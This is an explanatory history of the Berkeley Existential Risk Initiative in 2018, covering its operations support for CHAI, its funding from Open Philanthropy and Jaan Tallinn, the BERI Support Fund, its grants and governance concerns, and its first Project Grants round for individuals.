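# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2018

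## What BERI was and where it stood at the start of 2018

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that supports university researchers who work on existential risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, founded it in early 2017. BERI is not part of any university, and its staff and contractors do work that universities do slowly or not at all, such as finding an engineer at short notice or staffing a weekend event. This help, usually called operations support, includes hiring, contracting, event, technical and administrative work that researchers would otherwise have to do themselves. BERI also had a program that gave grants to other organisations and, from 2018, to individuals.

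An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Few people studied such risks when BERI began. In January 2018 a writer for *Science* (2018) called the subject "still a tiny field". Much of the work went on in a handful of university groups, and three of them matter most to BERI's history:

- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, opened in August 2016. Its researchers try to ensure that AI systems benefit people. It was BERI's first and main partner.
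- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, which closed in 2024, had four areas of work in 2017: the safety of AI, strategy for AI, biological risks, and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions bear on humanity's long-run future.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge brings together several disciplines. CSER gives its subject as risks that could lead to the collapse of civilisation or to human extinction.

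### Why a university group might need an outside charity

Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded CHAI $5.6 million in the month it opened, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Despite this funding, the university had no staff free to help set up CHAI's first workshop, on 5 and 6 May 2017, and a student looked after the centre's website until BERI stepped in.

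*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy's page on its 2017 grant, reports the grantmaker's impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. The only examples on the page are the two jobs BERI had already done for CHAI.

In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI gave three reasons why a small charity could do better. It could try out several contractors on short projects before committing to one, with very little paperwork. It could decide quickly whether to pay for something, which matters when a researcher needs help urgently. It also had few restrictions on what it could fund. BERI attributed the first two advantages to its small size, so it might lose them if it grew.

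BERI also argued that academics and contractors have different career incentives. A young academic advances by publishing papers and gets little credit for cleaning up a software package or rebuilding someone else's result as usable code. A contractor who hopes to work in industry has more reason to do this work, because employers there value a finished product. A research group could therefore need software that none of its members had good reason to write but that someone outside the group would be glad to have written.

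BERI also hoped that its help would not only save researchers time but motivate some of them, by giving them "a deep sense of support from one's surrounding social context". In principle this help could go to people working on any existential risk, but in 2017 BERI limited it to those working on AI safety, the field in which its leaders had experience.

### The founder and the first $50,000

Critch already belonged to the small community that BERI was meant to serve. While earning a doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. After working as a trader in New York, he became a research fellow in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. He then took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and BERI. In March 2018 MIRI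 announced that he had accepted a post as CHAI's first research scientist, although his CV lists his work there as starting in 2017.

So the same person helped start both BERI and its first beneficiary, CHAI. That gave BERI first-hand knowledge of what CHAI lacked. It also meant that the executive director, who vetted each task before BERI accepted it, had close ties to the group that stood to gain most.

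BERI became a legal entity in February 2017, and Critch asked Nick Beckstead for $50,000 to get it going. Beckstead managed the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donors' money on the EA Funds platform. On 21 March the fund paid out everything it held, $14,838.02, to BERI, as Beckstead explained in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). The remaining $35,000 or so came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money goes.

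Beckstead backed BERI because he thought an organization outside the universities could give researchers "swifter, more agile support", and because he knew Critch and believed Critch could make it happen. He saw himself as a natural first funder for new ventures, so he did little to check whether anyone else would have funded BERI. He expected that he could look again in a year or two, in 2018 or 2019, and get a sense of how helpful it had been.

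### The Open Philanthropy grant

A few months later BERI asked Open Philanthropy for much more. It had about $50,000 available when it wrote the proposal: some $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan due for repayment within the year. It had no full-time staff. Critch was its volunteer executive director, and it also had a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors who helped with events and internal work.

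BERI asked for $403,890 to cover the next year and a half, and said it could use another $245,810 if a funder were willing. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded the $403,890 but not the additional amount.

| Part of the budget | Cost over 18 months | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core operations | $162,490 | Part-time deputy director, part-time operations manager, contract writer and editor | Funded |
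| CHAI collaboration | $241,400 | Contractors to work for CHAI | Funded |
| Additional work | $245,810 | More work for the same kinds of contractor, for CHAI or for other researchers | Not funded |

About 60% of the grant was for contractors at CHAI. BERI listed the roles roughly in order of priority, starting with a machine learning engineer who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. BERI told Open Philanthropy that the engineers it hired would help CHAI develop AI virtual assistant software. The remaining roles, in the order listed, were a generalist for special projects (such as researching design firms and ergonomic desks), an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python developer and an illustrator.

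The core budget was partly meant to let Critch step back from managing BERI. He was a full-time researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. The deputy director would support him and might eventually replace him.

BERI wanted eighteen months of funding at once because it had little to offer except people's time, and it found it hard to recruit contractors without promising them at least a year of work. It did not intend to promise a year to people it had not yet worked with, and its policy was to start each worker with a small trial engagement, typically two months long, before assigning any project that needed much training or supervision. BERI expected to try a few people for some roles before finding the right one, and it budgeted for several trials per role.

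The list of posts was a plan, and BERI warned Open Philanthropy that it would move money freely between roles within a collaboration, so the list is poor evidence of what the grant eventually paid for. This one grant was meant to support the CHAI work for eighteen months, from July 2017 to the end of December 2018, which included all of BERI's second year.

### Two jobs for CHAI

When BERI applied, it could cite two completed or continuing projects. The first was the May workshop. CHAI had arranged it at short notice and outside office hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, a UC Berkeley administrator who assisted Russell, called Heston extremely helpful because "she was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone added that a standing partner who already knew the university's contacts and policies could provide the same help in future.

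The second job was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to begin a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained the site. BERI lent CHAI a contract web developer while the centre was hiring its own through the university. Researchers could now email the developer and usually have a change made the same day. Milli said that this was much faster than before, that it "requires almost no oversight", and that it left more time for learning about AI and AI safety.

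These are favourable accounts from people with direct knowledge, but BERI gathered them for a funding application, and both jobs were small. They are reasonable evidence that the idea could work at CHAI, but they include no estimate of hours saved. BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked, and perhaps estimates of researchers' time saved or interruptions prevented. It intended to share these records with funders in confidence and keep them off its website, so the public would see less evidence about its support work than its funders could.

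A second university, Oxford, was interested in BERI's help, but no work had begun. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's director of research, hoped that Oxford might benefit from BERI's help as its capacity grew, and FHI and BERI were discussing a few small projects.

### The semi-annual report and its date

BERI set out its next plans in its *Semi-annual report*. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates the report to 2018, and older versions of the EA Forum wiki's BERI entry cite it as August 2018. If that date were right, the plans would come from the middle of BERI's second year.

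The date is almost certainly a year too late. Issa Rice, who compiled the first version of Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, cited a page from BERI's site as "BERI's semi-annual report, August 2017" and recorded retrieving it on 9 February 2018, so it cannot have come out in August 2018. Rice cited the same page for the date of the first post on BERI's blog, 12 September 2017, so the report probably went online that day. The report also describes an organisation still building its internal operations and looking for people to join, which fits BERI when it was about six months old.

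An AI system wrote the abstract in Stafforini's bibliography, so its details may be unreliable. It describes research assistance BERI had provided and an inquiry into whether donations of property could help reduce risk. The main new plan was a personal assistant program to save researchers and advocates in the field time and attention. The program would extend the kind of help BERI had given with the CHAI website to all of a person's chores, but BERI had not yet developed it in August 2017. BERI also asked readers to tell it about small x-risk initiatives that needed funding, an early sign of a change that soon altered the organisation's scale.

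### The position on 1 January 2018

In the proposal, BERI had described its help as administrative, logistical, technical "and occasionally financial". By the end of 2017, the financial part was by far the largest. BERI announced its grants program on 25 September 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. More grants followed, including one during MIRI's year-end fundraiser. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists BERI among the largest of 341 donors, who together gave $2.5 million.

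Rice's timeline lists $470,000 of BERI grants between September and December 2017. BERI's total expenses for that year were $668,662, according to the tax-return figures in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. If BERI paid all of those grants before the year ended, they made up about 70% of its spending, and everything else it did in its first eleven months cost around $200,000.

The support work had grown too, though more modestly. Kyle Scott, who had been central to FHI's operations for several years, left Oxford to join BERI, as FHI (2017) announced in its third-quarter update. In December BERI helped FHI put on a lunch in Long Beach for AI safety researchers at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The same month it commissioned a programmer, Michael Keenan, to work on a tool that turns Google Docs into Markdown, a plain-text format that many blogs require. BERI was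 also trying out a separate computing grants scheme, which it had announced on 1 December.

BERI's income for 2017 was $8,278,780, most of it from a gift of about $5 million from Jaan Tallinn to its grants program in December. BERI entered 2018 with net assets of $7,610,118, more than eleven times its 2017 spending. Little of this was a reserve for operations support, since Tallinn had given his money for grants. The work for CHAI still depended mainly on the Open Philanthropy grant, whose budget had twelve months left.

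## How BERI supported university groups, and who did the work

### From a request to a hired worker

BERI's support work began when researchers, or the staff who looked after them, told BERI about a job that nobody at their university could do in time. BERI discussed with them whether it could help. According to BERI's 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, Critch, the executive director, then vetted the task for its impact and its "replaceability", in consultation with BERI's advisors. The proposal did not define these terms, but in their usual sense, a task has impact if doing it would help reduce existential risk, and help is replaceable if someone else would have provided it anyway. CHAI's workshop in May 2017 easily met the replaceability criterion because the university had no staff free to help.

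Once Critch had approved a task, BERI looked for someone to do it and started that person on the usual two-month trial. The trial protected researchers as well as BERI's budget. Researchers had to provide some of the guidance on larger projects themselves, so a bad hire could waste the time BERI was trying to save them. But three trials in a row for one role would take six months, a third of the period that Open Philanthropy's first grant covered.

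Workers who did well could move on to larger assignments, and BERI hoped to build a network of people it could send to any project it thought worthwhile. With enough workers, it wanted to offer researchers almost any amenity that a company gives its staff, such as office snacks, help with booking travel, money for visiting researchers, and courses in mathematics and computer science. A university can pay for most of these things, so BERI's advantage was its speed and flexibility.

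The case for contractors was clearest in engineering. If CHAI wanted to build on an algorithm that another laboratory had published without usable code, a doctoral student might spend three months rewriting and testing it and have nothing to publish, since the result was already known. An engineer who did the same work would have a finished program to show employers. The argument is weaker when the code is part of the research, because an engineer would need either constant help from a researcher or enough grasp of the theory that they could reasonably expect to be an author of the paper. Turning theoretical algorithms into working code, one of the duties on BERI's list, is often this kind of work.

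### The thin record for 2018

The work that BERI's contractors did in 2018 is much harder to establish. *Transparency*, BERI's web page of public documents, links to annual reports only from 2020 onwards, and to financial statements for 2017 and 2019 but not 2018. Timelines Wiki, which draws on BERI's monthly updates, stops in April 2018 and lists no work for university groups that year. There is no readily available figure for the hours contractors worked in 2018 or for spending on each research group, and no list of who joined, who left and which planned posts BERI filled. The gap is partly deliberate, because BERI had decided to show its records of this work only to funders.

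In a May 2020 post, BERI said it had provided over $1 million in administrative and operational support since 2017. It did not claim $2 million until a similar post in April 2021. BERI spent about $8.0 million from 2017 through 2019, according to Siviq, a website that republishes figures from charities' tax filings. Support for researchers therefore probably made up less than a quarter of BERI's spending in its first three years, and perhaps only an eighth. In 2018 alone BERI spent $3,839,522, almost certainly more than all the support it had given by May 2020. These comparisons are rough because BERI did not say whether its support total included the salaries of its own core staff.

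The same post lists UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge as the universities where BERI had worked. It covers three years, so it does not show whether groups at all three received help in 2018. CHAI is the most likely to have received help that year, because the first Open Philanthropy grant was meant to pay for work there until the end of 2018.

BERI also described its purpose more broadly at this time than it did later. In its tax filing for 2017, which would normally have been due during 2018, BERI gave its main strategy as "to take on ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects important to reducing existential risk. An organisation that takes legal responsibility for a project can do much more than provide services such as web development. It can employ the project's staff, sign its contracts and answer for its mistakes. By BERI's filing for 2022, the main strategy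 was to collaborate with university research groups by giving them free services and support.

In June 2018 BERI also distinguished contractors from individuals it would give grants to. A grant suited someone who, in BERI's words, "would need less oversight than a typical contractor". BERI thus provided supervision along with the workers it lent to research groups, and this took up the time of its very small staff.

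### Critch and his colleagues

Critch had hoped to spend no more than one day a week on BERI, and in 2018 he seems to have managed it. He was president of the BERI Support Fund, a separate entity incorporated that January in connection with the oversight of BERI's grantmaking. According to Siviq's copy of the fund's tax filing, he also worked an average of 7.7 hours a week, unpaid, for a related organisation. That organisation is almost certainly BERI, the only one the fund named as receiving its support. The fund's treasurer, McKenzie Ashkie, averaged 4.8 hours a week at the same organisation and earned $13,079.

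BERI did most of the fund's administrative work in 2018, and BERI's finance manager helped prepare the fund's return for that year. The 2017 staffing plan had no finance manager. It gave payroll, donations and legal compliance to a part-time operations manager, along with other duties, so BERI must have created the finance post by the time the fund filed the return. Rebecca Raible, who wrote BERI's activity update for February and March 2018, is another of the few people whom public sources connect with BERI's work that year.

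Critch spent most of his working week at CHAI. Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* lists him as working there full-time from 2017 to 2021, which agrees with his CV and suggests that he was already at CHAI when MIRI announced his research post in March 2018. So throughout BERI's second year, Critch decided which of CHAI's requests BERI should accept while probably working full-time as a researcher at CHAI.

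### The Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative

On 7 April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI), a project with no university partner. Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. Judging by its name, the project was probably meant to help the local network of people concerned with existential risk, many of whom worked outside universities. Timelines Wiki notes that the announcement included no specific activities.

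BAXCI had its own money at some point, because in 2022 BERI gave what remained of it to another organisation for a similar program. BERI's filing for 2022 does not name the recipient, but it lists a grant of $70,125 to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, a project that serves the same Bay Area community. The only other US organisation on the list received money for "Survival and Flourishing", which fits the closing of BERI's separate grants program. The recipient was therefore probably CFAR, which BAXCI's manager had come from.

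### More engineers for CHAI

In January 2019, just after the first eighteen-month grant ended, Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, either temporarily or permanently. This was slightly more than the $241,400 that the 2017 budget had allowed for all six kinds of contractor at CHAI. BERI had listed machine learning engineers first among the six.

Open Philanthropy explained briefly that, after conversations with "various professors and students", it believed CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. This is better evidence of demand than the testimonials in BERI's 2017 proposal, because the funder spoke to people itself and then made a grant based on what it heard. But some of those professors and students may have been CHAI's own, with good reason to want engineers whom someone else would pay for. The grant is also weak evidence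 of the quality of BERI's work in 2018. CHAI might have wanted more engineers because the first ones had been so useful, or because BERI had struggled to find any.

Austin Hoag, one of BERI's machine learning engineers, earned $138,135 in 2022. At that rate, the $250,000 would have paid one person for less than two years. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $705,000 to support CHAI for two years and, for the first time, to pay for machine learning researchers at BERI, though only for one year. That brought its three grants for the CHAI work to $1,358,890. If the change from engineers to researchers was deliberate, BERI was now employing people to do some of the research as well as the tasks that academics had little reason to take on.

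### Weak points of the model

Critch's position at CHAI helped him judge whether the university was likely to meet a request itself. He took no salary from BERI, so he had no direct financial reason to approve a task, but he was judging requests from his own colleagues. This conflict of interest would matter more once groups at Oxford or Cambridge wanted the same contractors as CHAI. He also had under eight hours a week to help run an organisation that spent $3.8 million that year, so he cannot have examined many requests closely. BERI kept its reasons for accepting or refusing requests confidential, so outsiders could not check whether it ever turned CHAI down.

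BERI's measure of success had a similar weakness. BERI found outcomes hard to predict because its purpose was partly to react to needs as they arose. Instead, it expected its collaborators to feel "satisfied and supported", which it considered a useful proxy for success to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators. This reasoning is sound if a research group does valuable work and knows what it needs, but satisfaction cannot show whether either is true. People are also easily pleased by free help, such as a new desk, that may not change their research.

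In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations and received 28 anonymous replies. Respondents reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone ahead, but more slowly or at a greater cost to the researchers. Critch had applied what was in effect the same replaceability test to each request beforehand.

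The percentages are probably too high. BERI mostly asked people it had helped recently, half of them did not reply, and those who did were guessing what would have happened without free help. The percentages also come from a time when BERI had many more partners than in 2018.

Having so few partners was a risk for BERI. All three grants it received from Open Philanthropy between 2017 and the end of 2019 were tied to CHAI, and the centre had already been hiring its own web developer through the university. If CHAI had learned to hire engineers the same way, much of BERI's support work would no longer have been needed. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $150,000 in general support to help it establish new collaborations.

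### Growth after 2018

BERI found new partners and changed how it chose them. In 2017, a researcher approached BERI with a particular task. From 2020, BERI publicly invited research groups to apply, in posts that also included a running total of its support.

| BERI's post | Support since 2017 | Universities named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Over $1 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| April 2021 | Over $2 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
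| 2022 | Over $4 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |
| July 2023 | Over $6 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT |

By 2023 BERI was also taking on research groups as "trial collaborators", a caution it had first applied to contractors. The help it offered them was similar to what it had provided in 2017. BERI's common examples were buying equipment, software and food, providing an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support research. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy granted $70,000 to enlarge the next year's cohort, and in January 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups.

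Critch's role shrank, as he had wanted. By 2022 Sawyer Bernath was full-time executive director and Critch, still unpaid, worked about an hour a week. He now estimates that he spends about an hour a month as BERI's president. BERI grew from 17 employees in 2022 to 30 in 2023.

Much of that later growth came from outside the university collaborations. BERI's largest program in 2023 was ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a ten-week course of research and seminars that connects scholars with mentors in AI alignment, interpretability and governance. BERI had many more partners than in 2018, but MATS cost $3,722,621, or 54% of BERI's spending that year, according to its 2023 filing.

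In 2026 BERI's *Our featured collaborations* reported that BERI had supported over 105 research groups and projects. That figure covers BERI's whole history and includes fellowship programs and policy initiatives, so it is not directly comparable to the 37 university groups of January 2024.

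## Where the money came from and which organisations received it

### Tallinn's gift and the money BERI could spend freely

BERI could afford to spend $3.8 million in 2018 because of donations it received in December 2017. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave about $5 million to its grants program. Timelines Wiki also lists two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 that month, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

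When a US charity accepts money for a stated purpose, it generally has to spend it on that purpose, and its accounts show it separately. Tallinn gave his money for grants, so BERI could not simply use it to hire another engineer for CHAI or to pay its operations manager. The terms of the gift are not public, and they may have allowed something for the cost of vetting and paying grants. The other $200,000 was unrestricted, and it was more than the $162,490 that Open Philanthropy had provided for eighteen months of core operations.

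A charity in this position can have large assets but little to spend on itself. In 2022, for example, BERI had net assets of $5.8 million, but according to Intellispect, a website that republishes tax data, only $724,671 of that was free of donors' restrictions.

The known gifts, including the Open Philanthropy grant and the first $50,000, total about $5.7 million, but BERI reported $8.3 million in income for 2017. Tallinn may have given part of the remaining $2.6 million, since his total support for BERI had passed $7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki. BERI names donors only with their explicit permission and reports all other donations as a single total for each year.

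### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018 BERI gained a sister charity, the BERI Support Fund. According to Timelines Wiki, the fund created more oversight of grantmaking, but the wiki doesn't explain how. The fund's 2018 tax return, which Siviq republishes, contains part of the explanation.

The fund was a California nonprofit corporation and a "Type I supporting organization", a charity that exists to help another charity, which controls it much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors.

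BERI's status as a public charity depended on drawing a substantial part of its support from the public, and the tax rules limit how much of one person's giving counts towards that. A supporting organisation does not have to meet this test, so it can accept a very large gift without endangering its status. This is useful for a charity with one dominant donor, but it is unclear whether BERI set up the fund for this reason.

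The return shows some safeguards. The fund could support BERI and other charities with similar aims, but not an organisation controlled by one of its donors or by someone related to that donor. The fund's directors had to disclose their financial interests and relevant family relationships every year. The fund also reported that it had accepted no gift from anyone who controlled BERI.

However, the fund's president, Critch, was also BERI's executive director and board chair. The other two directors were McKenzie Ashkie, the treasurer, and Raymond Arnold, the secretary. The return lists all three directors as independent, although the tax form's definition generally excludes anyone who earns as much from a related organisation as Ashkie did. Together, the three worked about an hour a week for the fund. The fund had no independent audit and no whistleblower policy.

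Almost all of the fund's money came from one gift of property valued at $1,532,801, which the fund sold within the year for $19,423 less. The donor's name is confidential. The return lists fundraising in Europe, which would fit Tallinn being the donor, but it also lists a gift or grant from a related organisation, and BERI was the fund's only related organisation. BERI may therefore have passed on property that someone else had given it, or it may have given only the remaining $300 of the fund's donations.

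The fund made no grants in 2018 and did not decide on any of the grants that BERI paid that year. It began some investigations but finished none, and its only expense was $3,984 for its office. It became active in 2019, when it spent about $1.1 million. In December 2021 it gave its remaining $16,680 to BERI and closed.

### Grants to organisations in 2018

BERI made three known grants to organisations in the first three months of the year:

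- $800,000 to CFAR in January, as general support to help it buy a permanent venue.
- $100,000 to CFAR in February or March, to develop LessWrong 2.0, a new version of an online forum about reasoning and AI.
- $5,000 to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in February or March, for a symposium on the ethics, safety and trustworthiness of AI agents.

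CFAR received $900,000 of the $905,000. BERI had also given it $100,000 in December 2017, bringing its total to $1 million in about four months. The AAAI had received $20,000 in November 2017 for a conference on AI, ethics and society.

The venue grant was an indirect way to reduce existential risk. A building for CFAR's workshops would help only if attendees went on to do useful work on such risks, or did that work better because of the workshops. A grant for general support also leaves the recipient free to change its plans.

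BERI almost certainly gave away much more after March. The three grants account for all but $2.9 million of its 2018 spending. Its support work had cost only a little over $1 million by May 2020, so most of that $2.9 million was probably grants, including the first Project Grants to individuals and any transfers to the Support Fund. The recipients and amounts are hard to establish because Timelines Wiki's coverage ends in April.

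Intellispect lists 18 BERI grants worth $5,923,837 from 2018 onward. The total is probably incomplete. For 2022, the site lists $91,121 in grants to two US organisations, but BERI's accounts for that year show another $298,299 in grants abroad. If the site also omits foreign grants in other years, its total would exclude any grant to Oxford or Cambridge.

Even less is known about the computing grants that BERI announced in December 2017. BERI called the scheme experimental, and Timelines Wiki lists no awards from it by April 2018. In June BERI presented its Project Grants round as the start of a larger program for individuals. This suggests the computing scheme had not become a regular program by then, though BERI may have made a few awards with little publicity.

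### The accounts for 2018

The tax filings give these totals for BERI and the Support Fund:

| | BERI | BERI Support Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,668,068 | $1,513,678 |
| Spending | $3,839,522 | $3,984 |
| Assets on 31 December | $5,875,157 | $1,509,694 |
| Liabilities on 31 December | $436,493 | $0 |
| Net assets on 31 December | $5,438,664 | $1,509,694 |

Siviq's figures show that BERI's income fell by about 80% from 2017 to 2018, while its spending rose almost sixfold. BERI was giving away money that Tallinn had donated for that purpose, so the resulting deficit of $2,171,454 was not in itself a sign of trouble. At the 2018 rate of spending, its remaining net assets would have lasted about 17 months, but BERI did not spend as much again until 2023.

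The two charities together held $6.9 million at the end of the year, only about $660,000 less than BERI alone had held at the start. BERI's liabilities grew from $67,964 to $436,493. Some of these liabilities may have been grants it had promised but not yet paid.

### Fundraising and outside scrutiny

In December 2018 Larks, a pseudonymous writer, published an annual guide for people thinking of donating to AI safety organisations. It compared each organisation's output that year with its budget, and considered how urgently the organisation needed money. The guide briefly included a section on BERI, but Larks removed it at BERI's request and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. A year later, BERI told Larks that it was not seeking public support.

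BERI would have been difficult to judge by the guide's method, which relied mainly on published papers. BERI mostly saved other people time, and a reader could not tell from a CHAI paper how much BERI had contributed. Still, Larks knew of nobody else attempting a similar review, so the removal left potential donors with little independent assessment.

Tax returns were a slow source of information. Critch signed the Support Fund's return for 2018 in November 2019, more than ten months after the year ended. Returns also show where money went, but not whether it did any good.

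BERI was a public charity, and US donors could deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. The public therefore had some interest in how it chose its grants, even if BERI did not ask the public for money and had received most of its funds from one wealthy person.

### One donor and a small circle

The main concern about the grants program is how few people were involved in getting Tallinn's money to the organisations that received it. Critch had co-founded CFAR, which received nearly all the money from BERI's known grants in early 2018. He had also been a research fellow at MIRI, to which BERI gave $200,000 in 2017. Soon after the two CFAR grants, Anna Salamon of CFAR began running BERI's Bay Area community project.

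None of this shows that the grants were bad or that anyone acted improperly. The field was so small that the people best able to judge an organisation had often worked there. Larks's guide argued that new organisations should get more of their money from people who know them closely. BERI itself had begun with a grant from Beckstead, who trusted Critch.

But that argument is stronger for a new organisation than for CFAR, which was several years old and could have shown its results to strangers. Someone who helped build an organisation may also find it hard to notice when its work is no longer worth funding. It is unclear who approved the CFAR grants, or whether Critch took part in the decision.

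In October 2017, before the large gift arrived, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and responsiveness. It drew on his earlier writing about "deserving trust", the idea that an organisation should act in ways that merit trust, whatever its reputation. The following month, BERI held two meetings for anyone interested in its work, one in Berkeley and one online. Its published bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy.

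These measures could have helped an honest grantmaker avoid mistakes, but they gave outsiders few ways to check its decisions. The Support Fund came closest to a formal check. Its rule against donor-controlled recipients did limit what a donor could do, but it would not have affected the CFAR grants, where the tie was between the recipient and BERI's own director. A short public explanation of each large grant, noting who had stepped aside from the decision, would have addressed the concern more directly.

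### The handover to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

BERI stopped channelling Tallinn's grants to organisations soon afterwards. In August 2019, Milan Griffes shared BERI's announcement that it planned to pass the work to one or more separate teams or processes (Griffes, 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*). Critch, whom BERI described as "instrumental" in the grants, would oversee the change and probably remain an independent adviser to Tallinn. The announcement did not cover grants to individuals.

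One successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch established with Tallinn's support. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants program for organisations, money that originally came from Tallinn. This moved the grantmaking out of BERI but kept the same main donor and, at first, the same central adviser.

The method of choosing grantees has changed more than the people involved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now uses a regularly changing group of independent assessors, who can support applications outside its funders' priorities. Andrew Critch helped develop the process they use, the S-Process. This way, no single organisation's director has to choose among groups he knows well, although the funders' priorities still guide the results.

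SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, more than sixteen times BERI's total spending in 2018. BERI was an applicant in that round, and SFF recommended $549,000 for BERI's general support, with $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

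## The first round of grants to individuals

BERI also used some of Tallinn's money to pay individuals, through a competition for Project Grants with a planned budget of $750,000. Rebecca Raible posted the call for applications on the EA Forum on 8 June 2018, with a deadline of 30 June.

### Who could apply

BERI wanted people who could do valuable work with less oversight than a typical contractor. Unlike contract work, the grants had no trial period, so BERI had to judge applicants mainly by their applications and what others said about them.

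Applicants could propose almost anything, as long as they could explain how it would improve humanity's long-term prospects. BERI's examples were:

- writing a book or research paper
- making an educational video
- forming a reading group for science and engineering students concerned about existential risk
- organising a conference, talk or workshop
- providing operations support to an existing organisation or individual for a set time

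The call was therefore broader than BERI's support work in 2017, which covered only AI safety. The last example was much the same as the work BERI's contractors did, except that the grantee would propose and run the job.

BERI expected some grantees to cut their hours at work and others to use free time they already had. People from any country could apply if they had a working knowledge of English.

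### The limit on each grant

The most a person could receive depended on how much time they gave to the project. For a share *t* of full-time work, BERI set two limits:

- total grant per year ≤ *t* × $300,000
- salary per year ≤ *t* × $150,000

The total included salary and project expenses. BERI counted one eight-hour day a week as 20% of full time.

| Share of full time | Hours a week | Maximum total per year | Maximum salary per year |
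|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% | 16 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 100% | 40 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

Someone working two days a week could take up to $60,000 as salary, and anything above that had to be spent on the project. These limits were generous, since the full-time salary cap was higher than the pay of one of BERI's own machine learning engineers in 2022. But two and a half full-time projects at the maximum would have used up the whole budget.

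Grantees could also ask BERI to keep part of the grant and spend it on their behalf, for example by reimbursing expenses or paying contractors. They would not receive that part as income. This let an individual use some of BERI's administrative help without becoming one of its partners.

### Rules for people with other jobs

BERI would not fund anyone whose total work for BERI and other employers would exceed 50 hours a week. A person with a 40-hour job could therefore spend ten hours a week on a project without changing that job, and be paid at most $75,000 a year for the project. To spend 16 hours a week on it, they would have to cut the job to 34 hours.

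If a grant meant working less for an existing employer, the applicant had to negotiate the change openly. BERI asked for the employer's written agreement to the shorter hours for the length of the grant. This protected employers, some of which might be charities working on the same risks, from paying for time that BERI was also paying for.

A grantee could ask to treat the project as a collaboration with their employer, which might have useful equipment or contacts. The employer then had to treat the grantee as an independent collaborator during the hours BERI paid for.

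BERI's rule on intellectual property depended on an applicant's employer. If the employer was a public charity or a university, BERI gave it all of BERI's rights. This simplified negotiations, and BERI thought it valuable for other charities to build up knowledge about existential risk. BERI said it could not do the same for other employers, probably because US charities may not use their funds mainly to benefit a private business. Applicants who worked for a company could instead submit an offer from it with terms favourable to BERI's mission, which the selection committee would consider.

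### How BERI planned to choose

BERI promised an anonymous selection committee of at least three people. Each member needed at least a year of leadership, management or research experience at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. At least 21% of the members had to come from outside BERI, so a committee of three or four needed only one outsider.

The committee would rank the projects and fund them from the top until the money ran out, although BERI could change the budget if the applications were better or worse than expected. BERI would notify the chosen applicants by 31 August, and they would then have four weeks to reach any agreement they needed with their employers. If some could not, BERI might offer their places to people on a shortlist.

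The grants to individuals were much slower than the help BERI gave to research groups, since an applicant might wait two months after the deadline for an answer.

### The power to take money back

Grantees had to finish their projects or send BERI a report explaining what had gone wrong and what they had learned. BERI could demand its money back if it thought that a grantee had not made a strong effort and that the lessons of the failure were not particularly valuable. It also assigned a "Grant Investigator" to each project to check that the grantee met the requirements.

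A commenter on the EA Forum welcomed the program but objected to this rule. The commenter suspected that much of the program's value would come from financial security, which would let people take on projects they could not otherwise risk. Much of that security would disappear if grantees thought they might have to repay the money six or twelve months later. The commenter asked whether BERI could offer regular check-ins, perhaps monthly, to reassure grantees that they were doing enough.

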